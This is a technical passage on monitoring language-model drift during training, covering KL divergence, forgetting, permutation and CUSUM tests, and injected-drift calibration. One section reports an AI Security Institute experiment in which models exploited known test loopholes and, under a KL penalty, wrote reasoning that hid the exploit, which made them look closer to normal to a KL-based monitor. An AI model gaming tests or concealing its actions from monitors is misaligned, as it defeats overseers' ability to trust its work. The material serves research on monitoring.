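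The choice of prompts may explain some of the failures. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new task's data are close enough to the old data. The paper also proves that, for bounded rewards, KL measured on the old task's prompts and prefixes limits the loss on that task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares changes in models' internal circuits, also measures KL on the tasks the model is supposed to retain. Measuring KL on old tasks gives up the main convenience of Shenfeld and colleagues' method, since the developer has to choose which old abilities to check.

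The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also produce some of the correlation between KL and forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher learning rates in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B could improve performance on the new task more but caused large losses on old ones. Larger steps also tend to move a model farther from its base, so KL and forgetting could rise together even if neither caused the other. The experiment with the minimum-KL answers suggests that the learning rate doesn't explain all of the correlation. *Tune for Retention* also found that losses in different old abilities were highly correlated, so testing on a handful of benchmarks can give a good idea of forgetting in general.

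### Large KL without harm

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty often leaves old abilities intact. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language model experiments, and performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty and found about the same balance between learning and forgetting in both, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert calls healthy also had no penalty.

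All of these runs used rewards that a program could check. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem is still correct no matter how far the model has moved from its base, but a learned reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar replies. A KL value that is harmless with a checkable reward can therefore be a sign of over-optimization with a learned one.

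Leaving out the penalty still has risks. Lambert describes TMax, a recipe for training agents that work through a computer's command line. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Training was stable on tasks with fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10 turns. The recipe's developers attribute such failures mainly to drift from the sampler, which KL from the base model doesn't measure.

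It is also unclear whether a penalty does more than slow training down. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues instead found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, but it is direct evidence that two runs at the same KL can have different proxy scores and the same quality.

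### A KL penalty that hid reward hacking

In theory, a model can cause serious harm while its KL divergence from the base model is small, and some recent experiments show a related problem in practice. In a preliminary investigation from June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models on coding problems whose tests had three known loopholes. The instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. The researchers chose problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time, so the loopholes were by far the easiest way to earn reward. The models learned to exploit them (reward hacking) both with and without a KL penalty.

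The penalty made the reasoning that the models wrote before their code less faithful. Olmo-3-32b described the hack in its reasoning without the penalty, but with it the model more often used a loophole without mentioning it or wrote reasoning that otherwise didn't match its code. This happened in all three random seeds. For Qwen-2.5-32b, which had one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful in one of these ways without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

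The researchers' current explanation is that the models can use these loopholes without reasoning about them first. The reward then doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, while the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards what the base model would have written. Applying the penalty only to the code cut the share of unfaithful reasoning by about half. When the researchers kept the original penalty but slightly reduced the reward for unfaithful reasoning, the reasoning became faithful, although the models still exploited the loopholes.

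The KL on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in the run that discouraged it. A monitor based only on those tokens would therefore have rated the model that concealed its hacking as closer to normal. Plotting KL separately for reasoning and code would show the difference between the two, but someone would still have to read the replies to interpret it.

The penalty may also have limited the spread of bad behaviour beyond the coding tasks. In other tests, models that hacked openly showed about three times the rate of misaligned behaviour seen in models with less faithful reasoning. The loopholes were unusually simple, and the same three worked on every problem. It isn't public whether the leading companies use a KL penalty in this way, so we can't tell how common the effect is in commercial training.

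### Text distances and changes in user prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared text distances with lost performance in 192 settings. It measured how users' prompts differ over time, between user groups and between places, but didn't measure drift in a model's outputs.

They trained three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on different sets of prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. In each setting, they compared a model trained on one kind of prompt with an "oracle" trained on the same kind of prompt as the test set. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the loss rate is the share of comparisons that the first model lost to the oracle.

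The researchers measured the shift with MAUVE, the perplexity of the new prompts under the trained model, the Δ-score, and BLEU. The Δ-score uses embeddings to estimate how well one set of texts represents another, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences two sets share. The table gives MAUVE and the Δ-score, averaged over the three models. Lower values mean a larger shift.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | Loss rate |
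|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | not measured |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% |

Both measures showed the largest shift between locations, where the loss rate was also highest. But they showed the smallest shift between user groups, where the loss rate was about twice that for time and almost the same as that for location. BLEU also showed only a modest shift between user groups, at 0.49 compared with 0.57 for random samples. Perplexity was generally less sensitive, staying closer to its value for random samples. MAUVE was more useful within the comparisons over time, where both the measured shift and the loss rate grew as the gap between training and test dates widened.

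The study's design may explain part of the mismatch. In the comparisons over time, the oracle trained on prompts from all months up to the test month, so both models had trained on prompts from the same early period. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on prompts from different users or places. This difference alone could lower the loss rate for comparisons over time. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often reuse templates, so their prompts in an oracle's training data may include near-copies of the test prompts. The loss rate measures the advantage of training on matching data, which is only loosely related to how far the prompts have shifted.

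### How far a KL threshold carries over

A divergence threshold seems to carry over best between policies that differ only in size. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. They tested only these two sizes, though, and other differences between models matter more. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on general knowledge, a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning lost 0.3 points at a KL of 4.1, while a Qwen model trained on its own correct answers lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, so a KL threshold of 3.5 would have flagged only the Llama model.

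Changing the reward model can also change the threshold a lot. In the reinforcement learning formula, β fell as the reward model got larger, while α stayed about the same. If α/β is 3, the gold score peaks at a KL of e⁴, or about 55 nats. Lowering β by a fifth moves the peak to about 245 nats. The same change in the best-of-n formula raises the KL at the peak by only 56%.

Fresh human feedback during training should move the peak too. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues derive that with k equal rounds of training, each with a new reward model, the total KL at the peak grows with k². The peak for four rounds would therefore come at 16 times the KL of the peak for one. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

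A KL threshold is therefore useful mainly for repeated runs with the same task, training method and reward model. Moving it from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, or from general knowledge to Countdown, can make it wrong by a factor of ten or more. A new task, method or reward model needs a new threshold, based on direct measurements of quality at several values of KL.

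## How should a drift monitor be calibrated and tested?

Suppose a developer is training the therapy chatbot against a learned reward model. At each checkpoint, the monitor draws 8 replies to each of 32 fixed prompts, computes the log-probability of all 256 replies under the checkpoint and the base model, and plots the average log-ratio. It also uses MMD to compare the replies' embeddings with those of stored replies from the base model. Before using these curves to trigger an alarm, the developer has to find out what they look like when nothing is wrong and how large a change must be for them to detect it.

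### Readings when nothing has changed

A developer can start by running the monitor on two copies of the base model. The MMD readings will scatter around zero because two samples always differ. The KL reading should be exactly zero if the same program scores every reply under both copies on the same hardware and in the same batches. A nonzero KL reading comes from the hardware or software, so the developer should repeat the comparison on every GPU type and program version that the training run might use.

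*DiFR* shows how large these harmless differences can be. Many inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total, so two setups with the same random seed choose the same token unless their scores differ. The researchers generated several hundred thousand tokens with each setup and rescored them with a reference setup on an H200 GPU. They recorded how often the choices matched and the margin by which the reference's preferred token beat the chosen one, which is zero when the two match.

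| Setup | Llama-3.1 8B: tokens that match | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens that match | Qwen3-30B-A3B: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and engine | 99% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Work split over four GPUs | 99% | 98% | 0.00 |
| Older GPU type (A100) | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Hugging Face engine | 99% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit cache (a real change) | 97% | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights (a real change) | 92% | 93% | 0.05 |

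For Llama, the harmless differences are clearly smaller than the real changes. But for the Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts network, switching to the Hugging Face engine changed the average margin about as much as storing the weights in 4 bits. *DiFR* therefore leaves these runs out of its main null distribution and says that users must decide which differences to accept.

A broad null distribution makes real changes harder to detect. When the null covered both GPU types, 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect a rise in the Qwen model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a single GPU type, a few thousand tokens were enough. Keeping a monitor's hardware and software fixed is often the easiest way to make it more sensitive.

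Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* When a standard inference engine and the trainer ran a 7-billion-parameter model with identical weights, they differed by 0.0008 nats per token, or 0.16 nats over a 200-token reply. Using 8-bit numbers in every layer raised the gap above 0.5 nats per token. The same 8-bit recipe produced a gap of only about 0.01 nats per token on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so a null distribution measured on one model can be badly wrong for another.

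### Ordinary training also moves the model

A test of whether the checkpoint equals the base model will soon raise an alarm in any successful run, because training is supposed to change the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, the Hamming test often detected a change after only 42 steps. Such an alarm is correct but doesn't help the developer, who needs to know whether the model has drifted more than usual. Judging that requires readings from earlier runs that turned out well.

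A few earlier runs aren't enough to set a strict threshold. If a new run is no different from m earlier ones, its reading at a given step has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the highest. With three earlier runs, an alarm set at their highest reading would therefore have a 25% chance of going off falsely at that step. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 earlier runs.

Li and colleagues trained several copies of a small Qwen3 model normally and used the average KL between pairs of copies, which they called the noise floor, as a unit of measurement. They then trained models with faulty samplers and various corrections, and measured each model's KL from the normal ones. Normal training reached 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Models within 1.1 times the noise floor reached 43% to 46.5%, while those at about twice the floor reached only 30% to 32%. An alarm set at twice the noise floor would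 therefore have been too lenient here. Accuracy did not always fall as KL rose, since a model at 12.7 times the floor reached 26.4% and one at 4.5 times reached 20.9%.

### Permutation tests

For distances computed from samples, shuffling the labels of the pooled replies, known as a permutation test, can supply the null distribution at each checkpoint. If b out of B shuffles give a distance at least as large as the actual one, then

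p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

If the two models are the same, the actual labelling is one of many equally likely ones, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

The shuffles should move whole replies and keep each reply with its prompt. Shuffling single tokens would treat them as independent, but Zakharov and colleagues point out that the embeddings of tokens in a sequence depend strongly on one another. In the extreme case, where all 200 tokens of a reply carry the same information, the 256 replies contain 256 independent values instead of 51,200, and the true standard error is 14 times the one calculated from the token count.

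*Model Equality Testing* mostly built the null distribution without shuffling, by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and recording the distance between them each time. This takes more replies than shuffling but can give the test more power. It suits a training run because the base model never changes, so the developer can build the null distribution once and use it at every checkpoint, as long as the prompts and sampling settings stay the same.

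### Why repeated looks need a different test

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Over T independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^T, which is 93% for a year of weekly tests, as *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out. The paper adds that successive tests in real systems often share data, so this calculation is only approximate.

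Testing after every observation is even worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies evaluation pipelines in which the judge is a language model that may itself drift. A standard rolling-window test, repeated after each observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 67% from another. In up to 16 of 60 streams with drift, the alarm came before the change, so some apparent detections were also false alarms.

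One remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. Let z_t be the number of standard deviations by which reading t exceeds the normal value at that step. The monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, for example 5. The subtraction of 0.5 keeps ordinary noise from building up. If drift holds the readings one standard deviation too high, this rule takes about 10 readings on average to raise an alarm. A rule that waits for one reading 3 standard deviations too high takes about 44. Both rules give a false alarm less than once in 700 readings if the noise is normal and independent.

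Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors models that predict patients' risk of disease, tried CUSUM thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations. In one group of patients, the highest threshold eliminated false alarms but would have left a degraded model scoring patients for longer. The paper recommends no default threshold and instead advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then setting the threshold on data from the population being monitored.

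A betting test can control false alarms however often the developer checks the results. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses this approach. Suppose that in good runs at most 2% of replies have a log-ratio above some limit. The developer starts an imaginary account with a balance of 1 and draws prompts at random. Each reply above the limit multiplies the balance by 2.47, and every other reply multiplies it by 0.97. If the share above the limit is still 2% or less, the expected balance never exceeds 1, and the probability that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can check the balance after every reply and stop when it reaches 20. If the share rises to 5%, the balance takes about 180 replies to reach 20.

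That figure applies if the change is present from the start. If the share is 1% for the first ten checkpoints of 256 replies each, the balance falls to about e^(−54). If the share then rises to 5%, the balance would take about 3,500 more replies, or 14 checkpoints, to reach 20. Resetting the balance whenever it falls below 1 avoids this delay, but *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such a reset removes the formal guarantee. The false-alarm rate then has to be measured in experiments.

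### Setting alarm levels by simulation

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitored language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. For each detector, they simulated 200 streams of decisions without drift and set the alarm level so that at most 5% of the streams raised an alarm. This accounts for repeated testing because the 5% limit applies to whole streams instead of single tests.

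The false-alarm rates on fresh streams without drift ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the detector and model. Saeed and colleagues call their calibration somewhat optimistic, though the rates average about 5%. Part of the spread is probably noise, since measuring a 5% rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 streams. For a developer, each stream would be a series of checkpoints. Resampling stored base replies can produce enough series to calibrate the MMD alarm, but it can't reproduce the variation between training runs.

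Alarm levels also transfer poorly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules on GPT-4o-mini for detecting drift in long dialogues and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues that were meant to be stable. In another part of the study, the dialogues meant to be stable deteriorated too, and for one measure no threshold met the 5% target in most settings. A monitor calibrated on faulty runs has the same problem, because its null distribution already includes the failure.

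### How many replies?

The standard error of an average log-ratio is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent replies. If the standard deviation is 10 nats, 256 replies give a standard error of 10/16, or 0.63 nats. The difference between two checkpoints' estimates then has a standard error of 0.88 nats, so the true KL must rise by about 2.5 nats for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. Estimating a single KL to within 0.5 nats with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 replies.

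The 256 replies are not independent if some prompts have a much higher KL than others. Suppose half of the variance comes from differences between prompts. The average over 32 prompts then has a standard error of 1.33 nats as an estimate for all possible prompts, more than twice the figure for independent replies, but only 0.44 nats as an estimate for those 32 prompts alone. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint gives a smoother curve, but the curve describes only those prompts. The monitor's operators should occasionally use a larger, freshly drawn set to check that the prompts remain representative.

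Detecting rare behaviour takes far more replies. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by the behaviour's frequency, or about 30,000 replies for something that happens once in 10,000. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 256 replies, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on its frequency, with 95% confidence.

Noticing that a rare behaviour has become twice as common is harder than seeing it once. In 100,000 replies, a behaviour with a frequency of one in 10,000 appears 10 times on average, and 16 or more times by chance in about 5% of samples. If the frequency doubles, the count reaches 16 about 84% of the time. Generating text on this scale is feasible, since 30,000 replies of 200 tokens cost about $20 at a few dollars per million tokens, the price *DiFR* gives. Recognising the behaviour can cost much more if a human has to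 read the replies.

### Injecting known drift

The next step is to change the model on purpose and count how often the monitor notices. One method needs no training. Take any changed model q and simulate a policy that answers from q with probability s and from the base model otherwise. The log-ratio of each reply is then

ln [1 − s + s q(y)/π0(y)]

The developer can compute this from the two models' probabilities, and by drawing enough replies can find the true KL as precisely as necessary.

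For example, suppose q always writes the same new text, to which the base model assigns a probability of e^(−100). An alarm on the largest log-ratio will go off whenever this text appears among the 256 replies, so the detection rate is the chance that the text appears at least once.

| Share of replies with the new text | True KL in nats | Detected at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 92% |
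| 0.1% | 0.09 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 2.5% |

If the monitor raises no alarm at a checkpoint of 256 replies, that is good evidence against a new text that appears in 1% of replies, but almost no evidence against one that appears in 1 in 10,000. A hundred checkpoints contain 25,600 replies, which gives a 92% chance of revealing the rarer text if it was present throughout.

Adding random noise to the weights produces a broader kind of drift. Yu, Wang and colleagues added noise to a 7-billion-parameter model in proportion to the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. Noise of 0.15 standard deviations gave a divergence of 0.097 nats per token, and noise of 0.325 gave 0.39. A developer can produce drift of almost any size by adjusting the noise. But noise affects all behaviour at once, so the tests should also include changes that resemble likely failures, such as a model briefly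 trained to flatter users or one that answers differently on a single subject.

Saeed and colleagues show why testing a monitor on one kind of drift is not enough. They inserted four kinds of change into the data their models received. The table gives the share of streams in which each of three detectors raised an alarm with Qwen3-0.6B, when every item after the change point came from the changed source.

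| Change | CUSUM on the model's confidence | CUSUM on embedding distance | Test on the frequencies of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Requests that no option fits | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Different frequencies of the correct answers | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Altered lists of options | 34% | 1% | 70% |
| No change (false alarms) | 2% | 6% | 6% |

All three detectors would have looked excellent if the developers had tested only new subject matter. But the detectors that score one item at a time missed a change in the frequencies of the answers, because each item still looked normal. The chatbot's move from 10% to 50% therapy replies is a change of this kind. Small differences in design can also matter. Another CUSUM, which measured confidence by the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, detected new subject matter in only 33% of streams. These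 experiments changed the inputs of a fixed model, so the percentages don't apply directly to a model in training.

The injected changes should include some close to the alarm level. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested a quick check that predicts, before training, whether a faster but less exact sampler will harm the result. The check was right in all eight cases. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, every estimate was either at most 0.030 nats per token or at least 0.408, so these cases did not test the check near its effective cut-off of about 0.27. A limit based on short pilot runs can also be too loose for a full run. The team's pilot runs looked healthy after 100 steps at 0.41 nats per token, so they took that as the limit for gaps during training, but a later run with a gap of 0.39 failed their quality standard at step 200.

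It also helps to test a monitor on changes that leave its usual reading flat. *DiFR* quantized a Llama model and then lowered its temperature until the average log-probability of its tokens under the original model matched the normal value. A detector based on that average did little better than guessing. *DiFR* also simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For the Qwen model, the average margin over 10,000 tokens did not reveal the bug, but a score based only on the most extreme 0.01% of margins separated the faulty batches from the normal ones perfectly.

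### What to log

Most of the useful curves can be computed from log-probabilities the monitor already has. Generating the replies takes most of the time, since scoring finished text is three to five times as fast, according to *DiFR*.

| Quantity | What it adds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL per reply, with reply length | The total drift, which longer replies can't dilute | None |
| KL per token, by position | Changes confined to the first few words | None |
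| Upper quantiles of KL over prompts | Changes on a few subjects | More prompts, with several replies each |
| Largest log-ratios and their replies | Rare new outputs, ready to read | A little storage |
| Log-probabilities of saved base replies | Loss of variety, through KL(π0‖π) | One scoring pass |
| KL from the original base model | Drift across resets of the reference | Keeping the weights, about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits |
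| MMD with two different encoders | Changes that one encoder ignores | One more embedding pass and a separate null distribution |

Of the additions, the quantiles take the most compute. With 32 prompts, the top tenth contains only three, and the average of 8 replies to one prompt is still noisy. A set of 500 prompts with 16 replies each requires 8,000 replies, so a developer might run it at every tenth checkpoint. Replies from the training run can be used instead if they cover enough subjects.

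It is better to set alarms on only two or three curves that together detected all the injected changes, divide a total false-alarm rate of 5% among them, and use the other curves to find the cause. With seven independent alarms, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 30% of healthy runs would have at least one false alarm.

### After an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the developer should first draw a fresh batch from the same checkpoint, because the highest of many noisy readings tends to be too high. The developer should also run the base model through the same monitor on the same day. If the base model's reading against its own stored results has also changed, the hardware or software has changed and the null distribution no longer applies. If only the checkpoint's reading has changed, the prompts with the highest KL and the replies with the largest log-ratios are the best place to start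 reading.

Direct checks should be used to determine whether the change is harmful, and they should run on a schedule even when there is no alarm. For the therapy chatbot, they would include factual questions about medication, harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and blind comparisons in which people choose between old and new replies. If the model reasons before it answers or uses tools, someone should also compare its stated actions with its actual ones. These checks don't have to be large. A test of 250 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from a known 90% to 85%, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

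Some failures are easier to find with a specific check than with any distance measure. *DiFR* cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most likely token, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions and code contained obvious syntax errors. A program could check for these faults by counting replies with characters from the wrong script and trying to parse every piece of code. It would need neither a base model nor a null distribution of divergences.
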